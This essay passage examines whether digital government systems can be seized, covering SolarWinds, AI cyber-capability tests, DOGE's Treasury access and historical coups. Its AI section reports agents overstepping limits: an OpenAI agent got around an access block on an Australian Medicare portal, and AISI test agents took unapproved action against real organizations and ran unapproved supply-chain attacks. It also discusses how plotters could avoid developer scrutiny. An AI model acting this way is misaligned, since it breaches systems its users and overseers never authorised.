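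Reproducible builds are meant to catch this kind of tampering. Independent teams build the program from the same source code, under the same conditions, and check that their results match the supplier's exactly. If they do not match, someone may have interfered with the supplier's build. But the teams need the source code, which many commercial suppliers keep secret. The method also cannot detect malicious code already in the source, or honest mistakes like the SharePoint flaw, because every build will include them.

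A component inventory lists the parts of each program and where an agency has installed it. When CISA ordered agencies to disconnect Orion, an agency with a good inventory could have found its copies in minutes. However, an intruder's code will not be on the supplier's list of parts, so an inventory is more useful for cleaning up after a break-in than for detecting one.

Separate administrator accounts limit the damage after a break-in. A monitoring program that can only read information about a network gives an intruder much less control than one that can also change settings. Likewise, an account used to manage email should not be able to change payments. At Microsoft, the separation between consumer and organizational accounts should have limited what the stolen key could access, but it did not because of the second flaw. Agencies could not have prevented this by organizing their own accounts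 better, since the forged tokens bypassed the login.

In 2020, none of 23 federal agencies had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply chain risks, according to GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Implement Recommendations to Manage Supply Chain Risks* (2021). After SolarWinds, the White House planned to improve monitoring, starting with the nine compromised agencies (White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021)). The State Department's 2023 alert suggests that this was sensible, because an agency with the right logs can notice an intrusion that its supplier has missed.

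### One supplier or several

A government can also divide its agencies among several suppliers. Suppose ten agencies use one supplier, and intruders have a 5% chance of compromising it in a given year. If the agencies split evenly among five suppliers, each with an independent 5% risk, the chance that at least one supplier is compromised rises to about 23%. But each compromise exposes only two agencies, so the average number exposed per year stays at half an agency. The chance that all ten are exposed falls from 5% to about one in three million.

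Five suppliers also take more work to inspect, so if the same security staff cover them all, they may check each one less thoroughly. Suppose this raises the risk for each supplier to 8%. The average number of exposed agencies then rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the chance of at least one compromise rises to 34%. The chance that all ten agencies are exposed is still only about three in a million. More suppliers may therefore help a spy who would settle for any ministry's files, but they hinder a usurper who needs many agencies at once.

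These calculations assume that each agency depends on a single supplier and that the suppliers share no weaknesses, but either assumption could be wrong. If every agency buys email from one company, identity checks from another and network monitoring from a third, an intruder may be able to reach all the agencies through any of the three, so adding suppliers creates more ways in. Competing suppliers may also use the same components or rent the same cloud servers, so one weakness could expose several of them at once.

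The main argument for concentration is that a large supplier can afford better security staff than a small one. But the Board found that Microsoft lacked controls its competitors had, which weakens this argument because size did not guarantee good practice. Real alternatives also let a government compare suppliers and leave a bad one. However, replacing email or identity software across a ministry can take years, so a second supplier that exists only on a procurement list is little use in an emergency.

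Dividing all its software among many suppliers is probably not worth the cost for a small state, which would do better to focus on the systems that let whoever controls them give orders. No single company should be able to change all of these systems, and the state should keep logs of any changes, stored on machines that the company does not run.

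## What AI adds to attack and defence of government networks

The SolarWinds intruders exploited only a small fraction of the customers they could have reached, probably in part because each break-in took skilled people's time. AI agents can now do some of that work, so a smaller group could attack a government, and could attack more agencies at once.

### How AI could shrink the group

Breaking into a ministry's network can take one specialist to find a flaw, another to write the program that exploits it, and a third to work out how to get from the first machine to the one that matters. A foreign intelligence service can hire these people, but anyone coup plotters approach may report them. If each member of a plot has, for illustration, a 5% chance of giving it away, a group of 20 has a 36% chance of keeping the secret, while a group of three has an 86% chance. A plot therefore becomes much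 easier to hide if AI agents can replace most of its technical staff.

The AI company might report the plotters instead. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company flags users who may be high risk and has trained its newest model to refuse them more often. Plotters could avoid this scrutiny with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

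Speed also helps a small group. Plotters who want a ministry's systems to fail on a particular morning may have to start breaking in months earlier and stay undetected until then. If the break-in takes a day, they can start much later, and the defenders have less time to catch them.

The number of targets matters most in a state with federated registers, such as Estonia. An attacker with a 30% chance of taking over each of ten independent registers would almost never take all ten. If AI agents worked on all ten at once and raised the chance for each to 80%, the chance of taking all ten would be about 11%. Separate registers would then give much less protection, even if they had no software in common.

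Most of these gains go to outsiders, because a minister can simply order an administrator to change a record.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

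A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the newer version also completed a second simulated network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

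AISI also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. On a set of narrower hacking tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% success rate at a task length of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the task length models could handle at that success rate was doubling every eight months, which is a little under threefold growth a year. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and another new model, GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends.

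These estimates are fairly rough. The human times for most of the tasks are experts' guesses, and only six tasks take eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview completed those six every time, so the tasks were too easy to show its limit.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cyber capability it calls "Critical." By OpenAI's definition, such a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The security company Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI, found somewhat less capability than this. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database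 program. Such a flaw could expose several registers at once if they all ran that program. But Astra solved none of the hardest category of challenges and had no success against fully hardened targets.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes the most recent and most worrying test, which used a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to a single fast run. At $168 each, a hundred such attacks would cost $16,800, which a small group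 could afford.

### What a test range leaves out

A test range is a practice network that differs from real networks in ways that matter to someone who wants to govern. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff watching for intruders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's usual security features, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users, no old systems and no outside cloud services.

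Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organizations' networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers its results a minimum because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

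The ranges provide the least evidence about staying hidden. The intruders in Albania were inside the government's network for about 14 months. In The Last Ones, a model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and a run on Zero Energy ended once the model had administrator control. Irregular did test evasion, and Astra scored 52% against its predecessor's 51%, although it had improved sharply at finding and exploiting flaws. So the models seem to be getting better at breaking in much faster than at avoiding notice. That makes them less useful to someone who wants to govern through a system and must therefore keep control of it after breaking in.

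### The Medicare portal and the autumn attacks

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent used the portal normally until it was denied certain information, then found a way around the block. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that there was no evidence it had accessed patient records.

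OpenAI did not notify the government until September 10, twelve weeks later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to the same article.

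The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, and he was probably right. The portal was an old system separate from the one that handles Medicare itself, and reading its files gave no control over anyone's treatment or payments. The agent had no political aim, and OpenAI said it had not intended the agent's actions. But the case shows that an AI agent can break into a government system without anyone deciding to attack it. The breach also reflects poorly on the portal's monitoring, since the government learned of it from the company responsible.

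On July 28, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unapproved action against real people and organizations. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unapproved supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI had written that month that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. These findings could both be correct because the two organizations ran different tests, but a government should not rely on the developer's findings alone.

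Several governments reported deliberate attacks using AI in the autumn. The European Commission detected one on October 22 and shut down several applications, most of which were back online by November 19. According to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), on November 25 Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach involving the system it uses to issue export permits, and it restored the system three days later. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled an attack that forced some services of Britain's welfare and pensions department offline.

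It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to these attacks. Canada said the attackers appeared to have used AI tools but did not name them. A government that has just been breached may also prefer to blame a powerful new technology rather than an unpatched server. Canada also said that many of the methods were well known and that AI mainly helped attackers find and use weaknesses faster. WXXI News reports outages in these cases, but no forged permits or altered pension payments.

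### Whether defenders can keep up

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers had models search their own cloud systems for configuration errors. A ministry doing this has an advantage over an outsider because it can give the model full access and does not need to hide. However, it has to fix every serious flaw, because an attacker may need only one.

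Some developers give defenders a head start. Anthropic let selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use Claude Mythos for defensive work under Project Glasswing. This is sensible, but it lets a private company decide who can prepare first, and a small state's tax office may not be selected. The head start is also short. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, and a ministry can easily take longer than that to replace an old system.

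The NCSC now advises organizations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if they cannot patch or monitor them. But an agency that installs every update within hours has little time to test for tampering or faults. SolarWinds customers trusted a valid signature when they installed the altered updates, and a configuration error in Estonia caused an outage in December 2025. Agencies could reduce these risks by trying each update on a few machines first, though this would cause a short delay.

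In Estonia, officials and researchers expect some attacks to succeed. Tanel Tammet, a computer scientist at Tallinn University of Technology, told ERR News in *How is Estonia protecting itself against intensifying cyberthreats?* that AI lets attackers do everything "10 times faster" and that almost anyone can now mount an attack. This is his impression, not a measurement. Mai Kraft, who heads RIA's cybersecurity center, said that complete protection is generally impossible and that organizations must be ready to recover quickly. At the North Estonia Medical Center, automated systems block most of the hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks each month. Analysts investigate 200 to 300 incidents, and about a tenth of those require the hospital to act.

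A state's patching speed probably depends less on how digitized it is than on whether it has an accurate inventory of its systems and someone with the authority to order a repair the same day. Digitization could help, because a highly digitized state has more technical staff, and shared software such as X-Road's lets one team prepare a repair for every member. Estonia's remote repair of its identity cards in 2017 supports this, although the repair took eight weeks to develop. Other cases make it hard to conclude that digitized states patch faster. South Korea is also highly digitized, but its list of systems was unreliable at the time of the Daejeon fire, and nobody can promptly patch a system that is missing from the list. Albania had put almost all its services online while leaving a server unpatched.

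## The difference between disrupting a state and commanding it

AI agents can now take over some well-protected test networks within hours, but governing through a network takes much more than access to it. To stop his opponents' pensions, for example, a usurper needs access to the pension system and an instruction that the system accepts as valid, such as a list signed with the right official's key. People or machines then have to carry out the instruction. The courts, banks and armed forces have to accept the result, or at least not interfere, and the cutoff has to remain in place.

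If an outsider had an even chance at each of these five steps, he would complete all of them about 3% of the time. A minister who can already log in, sign and have her orders carried out would have only the last two steps left, and at the same odds would succeed 25% of the time. The figures are illustrative, and the steps are not really independent. For example, once the army has accepted a new government, a court is less likely to reverse that government's orders.

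### Why most attackers get no further than access

Most attackers have no use for the later steps. The SolarWinds intruders wanted to read email, and Conti wanted a ransom from Costa Rica. An attacker who did want to give orders would often gain access without the authority to issue them. For example, an agency needs two officials to request a payment through the US Treasury. One enters the payments in a schedule and the other, the certifying officer, examines and approves it, according to the Treasury inspector general's report *Fiscal Service's Sensitive Payment Systems' Controls are Generally Adequate* (2026). An attacker with only one official's password therefore could not complete both steps.

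The DigiNotar intruder got further than most because browsers acted on his false certificates without human approval. Automatic systems are attractive to a usurper because a program may check only that a payroll list has a valid signature, while a clerk may wonder why two hundred judges have vanished from it. But the forged certificates were used to intercept private traffic, so no official had to decide whether to obey an order.

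The last two steps depend on people who may never touch the system, and better hacking tools do little to persuade them. A bank can question an odd payment list, a court can order the old one restored, and soldiers can refuse to remove the judge who gave that order.

### Why soldiers and officials follow a usurper

Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* (1968) describes a coup as infiltrating a small but critical part of the state and using it to cut the government off from the rest. In his account, this works because modern officials and soldiers are used to obeying any order that comes through the proper channels. It also requires a centralized state, because seizing the capital achieves little if regional leaders hold much of the power.

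A digital state seems to fit this description well. Its system administrators are a small and critical group, and its machines carry out orders that come through the proper channels more reliably than clerks do. But much of Luttwak's book is about how to keep loyal troops and police from intervening, and access to a land register hardly helps with that.

Singh's theory that officers back whichever side they expect to win explains why those troops might stand aside. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each player's best choice depends on the others'. Suppose a colonel prefers the legal government. He values staying loyal to a government that survives at 10, joining a successful coup at 4, and ending up on the losing side at −20. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, loyalty is worth 10(1 − p) − 20p to him, and joining is worth 4p − 20(1 − p). Joining becomes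 the better choice once p is above about 0.56. So he will help plotters he dislikes if he thinks they are somewhat more likely than not to win, and his help improves their chances.

Singh calls the plotters' bluff that most of the army has already joined them "making a fact," according to a review of his book in Australian Outlook. The review also notes that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said plotters need a public broadcast because each listener must know that everyone else has heard the same thing. Twitter does not provide that assurance. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* presents a related model, in which elites overreact to protests because protests are public.

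If this is right, some government systems are much more useful to plotters than others. A change to the payroll is private, because an officer whose salary stops cannot tell whether his colleagues' salaries have stopped too. An alert to every phone in the country, or an email to every official, is much more like a radio announcement, and could create the expectation that Singh describes, at least for a few hours.

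Even a good broadcast by plotters can fail if the government has another channel. In July 2016, plotters in Turkey forced a presenter on state television to read their declaration. President Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and asked his supporters to take to the streets, and the coup collapsed by the next day. Luttwak had advised plotters to hold one broadcasting station and disable the others. Disruption could help plotters by silencing the government during their own broadcast, but today they would have to block a great many channels.

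### What access DOGE gained

DOGE is an unusually well-documented case of newcomers gaining access to a government's central systems. President Trump created it by executive order on January 20, 2025, and told agencies to give it full and prompt access to their unclassified records and IT systems. In *State of New York v. Trump*, the main lawsuit over DOGE's access to the Treasury, Judge Vargas (2025) describes a two-person team there. Thomas Krause, the chief executive of a software company, led the team, and Marko Elez, an engineer who had worked for several of Musk's companies, was its technical specialist.

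Krause could view the payment systems only over the shoulder of staff who had access, but Elez had his own account. According to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), whose findings on access are still preliminary, Elez could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. On January 31 an administrator mistakenly also let him change data in the Secure Payment System, which agencies use to certify their payments. Someone had amended his access request several times, and the final entry listed the wrong level. Staff corrected the mistake within a day. Elez did not use the system in the meantime, and GAO found no evidence of changed data. He resigned on February 6 and lost his access the same day.

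The mistake was still serious. GAO says that Elez's account could have altered payment amounts that day. A change directly in the database might have bypassed the rule that two officials prepare and approve each payment. Staff might have caught it by comparing the database with the system that sends the money. But Treasury OIG found discrepancies between the two systems' records, which could make a deliberate change harder to notice.

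The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the records of federal employees. Twenty DOGE employees gained access to its systems between January 20 and March 6, 2025, according to *Clinton-Nominated Judge Says DOGE Illegally Accessed Data On Government Workers* (Stieber, 2026). The team reportedly locked out senior civil servants and emailed two million federal employees, offering extended paid leave to those willing to quit (Farrell and Newman, 2025, *Elon Musk Weaponizes the Government*). Farrell and Newman point out that Musk's people could address everyone at once, while employees feared that someone was watching their messages. In Singh's terms, this was the closest DOGE came to holding the radio station. But the email invited people to leave, so it did not test whether they would carry out an unlawful order.

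### Who could stop a payment

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service makes nearly 90% of federal payments but does not decide who should receive them. CBPP's *"DOGE" Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks* explains the process. (CBPP is a left-leaning research institute, and the author had been a senior budget official under President Biden.) An agency such as the Social Security Administration prepares a file of payees and amounts. The bureau checks the file against lists, such as those of dead people and barred recipients, and reports any problems to the agency, which decides what to do about them. Once the agency's certifying officer has properly approved the file, the Treasury has to pay, and that officer is responsible for the payment's legality.

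Someone who wants to stop payments can therefore pressure either the Treasury or the agencies. Treasury officials resisted. David Lebryk, the department's top career official, opposed the Trump transition team's requests for access and then left. Secretary Bessent played a key role in pushing him out, according to press reports quoted in a letter from two Democratic senators (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Reporting cited by CBPP says Krause argued for withholding one agency's certified payments even after the fiscal assistant secretary had told him he did not believe the Treasury had the legal authority to do so.

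On February 13 Krause took over the fiscal assistant secretary's duties, which included overseeing the bureau. He could then give instructions to the people who had logins without needing one himself. The appointment therefore brought him closer to command than a day of write access had brought Elez.

Pressure on the agencies met fewer obstacles because their political heads answer to the president. DOGE's team had started developing a way to intercept payments by the foreign aid agency USAID as they reached the Treasury. On January 27 the State Department decided to review USAID's payment files before they were submitted, which made the interception unnecessary. The team then helped flag payments from four other accounts. Of the five files flagged by February 10, the State Department released four on the same day and asked the bureau not to process the fifth, according to Vargas.

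The administration made its broadest attempt to stop federal money with a memo, without needing access to the payment systems. In January 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to pause grants and loans. A court blocked the freeze in March 2025, and an appeals court mostly upheld that decision a year later, according to Clark (2026), in *Appeals court upholds most of block on Trump spending freeze*. Agencies acted on the memo because it came from the president's budget office, and an intruder could not have used that authority for long.

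### Claims that auditors and courts have checked

Some of the most alarming claims about the Treasury have not held up well.

| Claim | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Musk's people could rewrite the payment software | Elez could edit a copy kept apart from the live systems, but could not publish his changes (Vargas) |
| One person could write to two payment systems | Elez could change data in one system for about a day, by mistake, and did not use it (GAO, Treasury OIG) |
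| A DOGE employee had improper access for over a year (Senate Banking Committee) | His data access lasted from January 31 to February 6, 2025 (GAO) |
| DOGE might be feeding payment data into an outside AI system | The government submitted evidence rebutting this (Vargas) |
| DOGE was "rapidly shutting down" payments to Lutheran charities, as Musk posted | Farrell and Newman had seen no confirmation when they wrote, three days later |

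Other failures are well documented. Elez sent unencrypted payment information to DOGE staff at another agency without approval, and the senators' letter says this potentially exposed the data of more than 350 people. The bureau had fully implemented only 5 of the 14 security controls that GAO examined. The evidence about what Krause learned is much weaker than the evidence about what Elez did, because looking over a colleague's shoulder leaves no log entry under Krause's name, and the bureau cannot list everything he saw.

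### Days to do harm, months to correct it

Nineteen states sued over the Treasury access on February 7, 2025, and a judge blocked it the next day. Even that quick ruling came after Elez had had a week of access and resigned. On February 21 Vargas barred the team from systems containing personal or confidential financial data. She declined to stop the team from developing ways to halt payments, because the harm the states had shown was the possible exposure of their bank details.

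The court later allowed DOGE staff to regain access on conditions. It admitted one trained and vetted team member in April 2025, and in May it extended access to others who met the same requirements, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*. The court dismissed the case in September 2026. *NY Judge Dismisses States' DOGE Treasury Data Access Suit* (Varona, 2026) reports that DOGE no longer existed by then and that the states had not alleged that they had ultimately lost any funding.

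The OPM case took longer. Judge Denise Cote blocked DOGE's access in June 2025, more than four months after it began. In her final ruling on October 20, 2026, three months after DOGE shut down, she found that the access had violated the Privacy Act but was unsure whether there was anything left for her to order. She wrote that the government had barely defended the access as legal.

In April 2026, an appeals court lifted limits on DOGE's access to Social Security data because the challengers had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The trial judge has since opened an inquiry into allegations that DOGE ignored her orders to stop using the data, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*. If the allegations are true, this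 may be the most worrying episode, because courts cannot reverse what officials do if officials ignore their orders.

Whether a delay of months matters depends on whether the harm can be reversed. The Treasury's systems make about 3.5 million payments a day, so one day of false instructions could cause chaos. The government could mostly repair this by paying what it owed, though some pensioners would have missed their rent. A backup can restore an altered register. No court order can recover data that someone has copied and passed on, and an agency is very hard to rebuild once its staff have gone. A usurper would want harm of this kind, which becomes permanent before a judge can rule on it. At USAID, the administration removed two officials over a weekend for trying to keep DOGE out of a secure room. On Monday employees could not enter the main office, and by July the agency had closed.

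### A digital coup or an elected president's orders

Snyder in effect called this a digital coup. Besides the access itself, the case for that term is that officials who objected lost their posts or left, a court found the access at OPM unlawful, and the administration tried to withhold money that Congress had approved.

On the other reading, an elected president was directing his own departments. The Treasury secretary approved the team's plan, and its members were Treasury employees. The administration also objected that the first court order wrongly distinguished between civil servants and political appointees, according to the legal news service Courthouse News. The administration maintains that DOGE only gave advice and left final decisions to others. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case about DOGE's records in which the parties dispute how much authority DOGE really had, according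 to The Western Journal's *Supreme Court Grants Trump Admin Request in Pivotal DOGE Case*.

"Lawful direction" is too generous, since winning an election does not entitle a president to break the Privacy Act or override Congress on spending. But "digital coup" is misleading, because DOGE's staff got their access through the president's authority, without breaking in. Elez would have had no standing to ask for a laptop without the president's backing. The one payment file known to have been held at the Treasury was held at the State Department's request. Farrell and Newman wrote that a takeover accomplished in a weekend was "not yet a machinery of power," and they expected the government's old and tangled software to get in the team's way.

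### Afghanistan and Myanmar after 2021

In Afghanistan and Myanmar, armed men seized the state before they took over its computers. By the time the Taliban entered Kabul on August 15, 2021, the army had collapsed across most of the country. The Taliban captured American handheld scanners that identify people by their fingerprints, irises and faces. They also took over ministries that held large databases, including the army and police payroll system, which the United States had funded to stop commanders from collecting wages for soldiers who did not exist. Guo and Noori reported in MIT Technology Review that month that the system held about half a million records. Each had around 40 fields, including the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for a recruit. The Taliban therefore had a list of their enemies, and records in occupied parts of Ukraine pose the same danger.

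How much the Taliban used the data is less clear. Human Rights Watch warned in 2022 that they controlled biometric systems that could help them find opponents. The United Nations counted at least 218 extrajudicial killings of former officials and members of the security forces by June 2023, but the killers may have found many of the victims through neighbors or paper files. A quick way to erase the payroll records might have helped protect these people, but a backup abroad would not have.

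Having the databases did not give the Taliban control of everything a government normally controls. They held the central bank's offices, but the United States froze about $7 billion of the bank's reserves, which were in New York.

Myanmar's army arrested the country's elected leaders on February 1, 2021, and cut phone and internet connections the same morning. It had taken control of the ministries by force and could issue orders in the proper form, but too few people would carry them out. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff stopped work, and many private banks closed their branches for weeks. German officials had similarly refused to serve the leaders of the Kapp Putsch in 1920.

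Computer systems became more useful to the junta later, when it was hunting for opponents. It pressed phone companies to activate interception equipment, and the Norwegian operator Telenor cited this pressure as a reason for selling its business in Myanmar. The junta also built a database for checking travelers against lists of wanted people. These systems made resistance more dangerous in the towns the army held, but the army still lost large parts of the country to armed groups.

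## Paper, local offices and officials who refuse

The strikes in Myanmar showed that a usurper needs many people to cooperate, and the case for paper records is based on that need. Paper files are scattered and slow to copy, and an order to change them has to pass through many people who can delay it, leak it or refuse.

### How much paper slows an order

Suppose a usurper wants to remove 10,000 opponents from the pension roll. An administrator of a central database could do it in seconds. If the records are paper files spread over 15 county offices, and a clerk takes ten minutes to find a file, amend it and initial the change, the job takes about 1,700 hours, or nearly three weeks for one clerk in each office.

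Suppose also that each office has an independent 20% chance of refusing or leaking the order. The chance that all 15 quietly comply is then 3.5%. If the usurper needed only a database administrator and one official to approve the list, with the same odds for each, the chance would be 64%. But on average only three of the 15 offices would refuse or leak, so he could still cut off about 8,000 people. Dividing the work among offices therefore mostly gives the victims warning and time. They get less of both if the clerks all fear the same police chief, because the clerks may then all comply.

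The sociologist Max Weber gave a reason to expect officials to comply. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he described modern bureaucracy as a hierarchy of trained, salaried officials who work by fixed rules and from written files. He thought such a bureaucracy, which in his day ran entirely on paper, would keep working smoothly for an occupying enemy who replaced only the people at the top.

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argues that teachers, police officers and welfare workers have too many cases and too little supervision to apply every rule as written, so their habits and shortcuts become the policy the public gets. A minister's order can therefore change a great deal by the time they carry it out. Lipsky did not present this as a defense against tyranny, and an officer with discretion can use it to harass people as well as to spare them.

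James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) calls a society legible when officials can understand it through standard surnames, maps and registers, which make it easier to tax, conscript or find people. By this definition, a complete card index on paper is more legible than a database full of duplicates and misspelled names. If Scott is right, some of the protection that people credit to paper comes from disorder in the records.

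### Berlin, March 1920

The Kapp Putsch is the best-known case of officials refusing to serve a usurper. On the night of March 12, 1920, a paramilitary brigade that the German government had ordered to disband marched on Berlin. It acted for General Walther von Lüttwitz and Wolfgang Kapp, a provincial official who proclaimed himself chancellor the next morning. The cabinet fled to Dresden and then to Stuttgart.

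Arnold Brecht, one of the officials left behind in the Chancellery, later described that morning in his memoirs (*Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920 (Retrospective Account, 1966)*). He remembered that the first decrees of the 1918 revolutionaries had looked bare without an official stamp, so he collected all the Chancellery's metal stamps and put them in his overcoat. When a man accompanied by two soldiers with hand grenades asked him to work for Chancellor Kapp, he replied that he knew only Chancellor Bauer, and left with the stamps.

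The stamps were a little like signing keys, but Brecht's story suggests that they were not decisive. Officials had worked for the new government in 1918 even though its decrees were unstamped. Brecht told the man in his office that they did so because the last imperial chancellor, Prince Max, had asked them to, whereas nobody with lawful authority had asked them to work for Kapp.

The most damaging refusal concerned money. *Gene Sharp's account of Kapp Putsch, Germany (1920)* reports that Kapp asked the Reichsbank, the central bank, for ten million marks. The bank refused because the request lacked an authorized signature, which every undersecretary in the ministries had declined to provide. Kapp then signed it himself, but the cashier treated his signature as worthless, even though Kapp's troops held the capital. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, Swarthmore College's collection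 of case studies, Kapp's government ordered representatives to take the money by force if necessary, but they refused to become "official bank robbers." *Der Generalstreik gegen den Kapp-Lüttwitz-Putsch im März 1920* (Schneider, 2021) adds that the bank would not release the rebel soldiers' pay.

Smaller refusals also slowed Kapp. His daughter came to the Chancellery on Saturday to draft his manifesto but found neither a typist nor a typewriter, so the manifesto missed the Sunday papers. Some cabinet posts stayed empty because qualified people would not take them. Telegraph clerks refused to obey too, but this hindered Kapp less because by the third day his men were deciding which messages to transmit.

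A payment system that required an undersecretary's digital signature would have blocked Kapp at least as firmly as the cashier did, and soldiers in the building would not have affected it. But if one administrator had been willing to give Kapp an undersecretary's rights, the system would have paid him. The cashier could still have refused, because he knew who the lawful government was.

### The strike and the state secretaries

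While the officials refused, the Social Democrats in the government called a general strike on March 13, and the largest union federation joined them that afternoon. By Monday, March 15, the strike covered the whole country, and Schneider puts the number of strikers at 12 million. Trains stopped, and Berlin lost its gas and electricity. Kapp offered the unions a place in his government, then threatened to have strike leaders shot. On the night of March 16 a battalion in Berlin mutinied in favor of the lawful government. The next day the city's security police demanded that Kapp resign, and he gave up that afternoon.

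Accounts differ on how much credit the officials deserve for this. Schneider, writing for a foundation close to the Social Democrats, says the unions saved democracy with their strike and mentions the civil servants only in passing. The historian Erich Eyck, whom Sharp quotes, gave the main credit to both the strike and the higher civil servants. Brecht divided the credit equally among the workers, the state secretaries (the ministries' top officials) and the shallowness of the venture. As a senior official himself, he may have been generous to his colleagues. Other accounts say much of the upper bureaucracy sympathized with the coup and was waiting to see who would win.

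The strike probably mattered more than the officials' refusals. Officials could deny Kapp money and signatures, but only the strike showed soldiers and police across the country that he could not govern. The refusals may have mattered more in the first two days, before the strike spread beyond Berlin, because they kept Kapp from looking like an established chancellor. The effects are hard to separate further because many officials also went on strike, though the civil servants' federation did not endorse the strike until March 16, the day before the putsch ended.

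Discretion protected the republic only where the people who had it were loyal, and local offices did not reliably resist the coup. In the eastern provinces a considerable number of officials sided with Kapp, and Prussia later removed 88 *Landräte*, the heads of its rural districts, for their willingness to follow him. At the start of the coup, Defense Minister Gustav Noske had asked his generals to stop the brigade. All but one or two refused, and General von Seeckt told him that the army did not shoot at the army.

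Brecht also saw that officials' resistance depended on which side the president took. In 1920 the elected president was still in office and opposed the coup, so loyalty to him meant refusing Kapp. In 1933 the president appointed Hitler chancellor, and most ministry officials again supported the president. Brecht lost his post within days. Officials who would refuse an intruder may therefore obey someone who first takes office lawfully, as the leader of a self-coup does.

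### The Dutch population register

The Netherlands had excellent paper records when Germany invaded in May 1940. Each municipality kept a card on every resident, in a standard national format that included religion. The register was in a sense federated, but this gave little protection because officials everywhere used the same format and followed the same instructions.

In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered Jews to register with their municipality. Nearly all of them did, partly because officials could check the population register for anyone who stayed away. Everyone aged 15 or over soon had to carry an identity card, and cards issued to Jews had a large J on them. Jacobus Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of inspecting the population registers, designed the card. He had proposed such a card before the invasion, but the Dutch government had turned it down.

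Amsterdam's statistical office also drew the occupiers a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews. Scott, who discusses the map in *Seeing Like a State*, argues that the records did not create the motive and that the same information could have helped a government feed the people listed.

About 75% of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about 40% in Belgium and 25% in France. The Dutch population register helps explain the difference, but probably not all of it. The SS had more power in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France, and the country had few places to hide and no border with a neutral country. Survival rates also varied widely among Dutch municipalities, though they all kept the same kind of registration card. In Paris, police had no official record of religion, because the French census had not included it since the 1870s. They ordered Jews to register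 in October 1940 and built a card index from the results. The lack of an existing record delayed the persecutors by some months at most.

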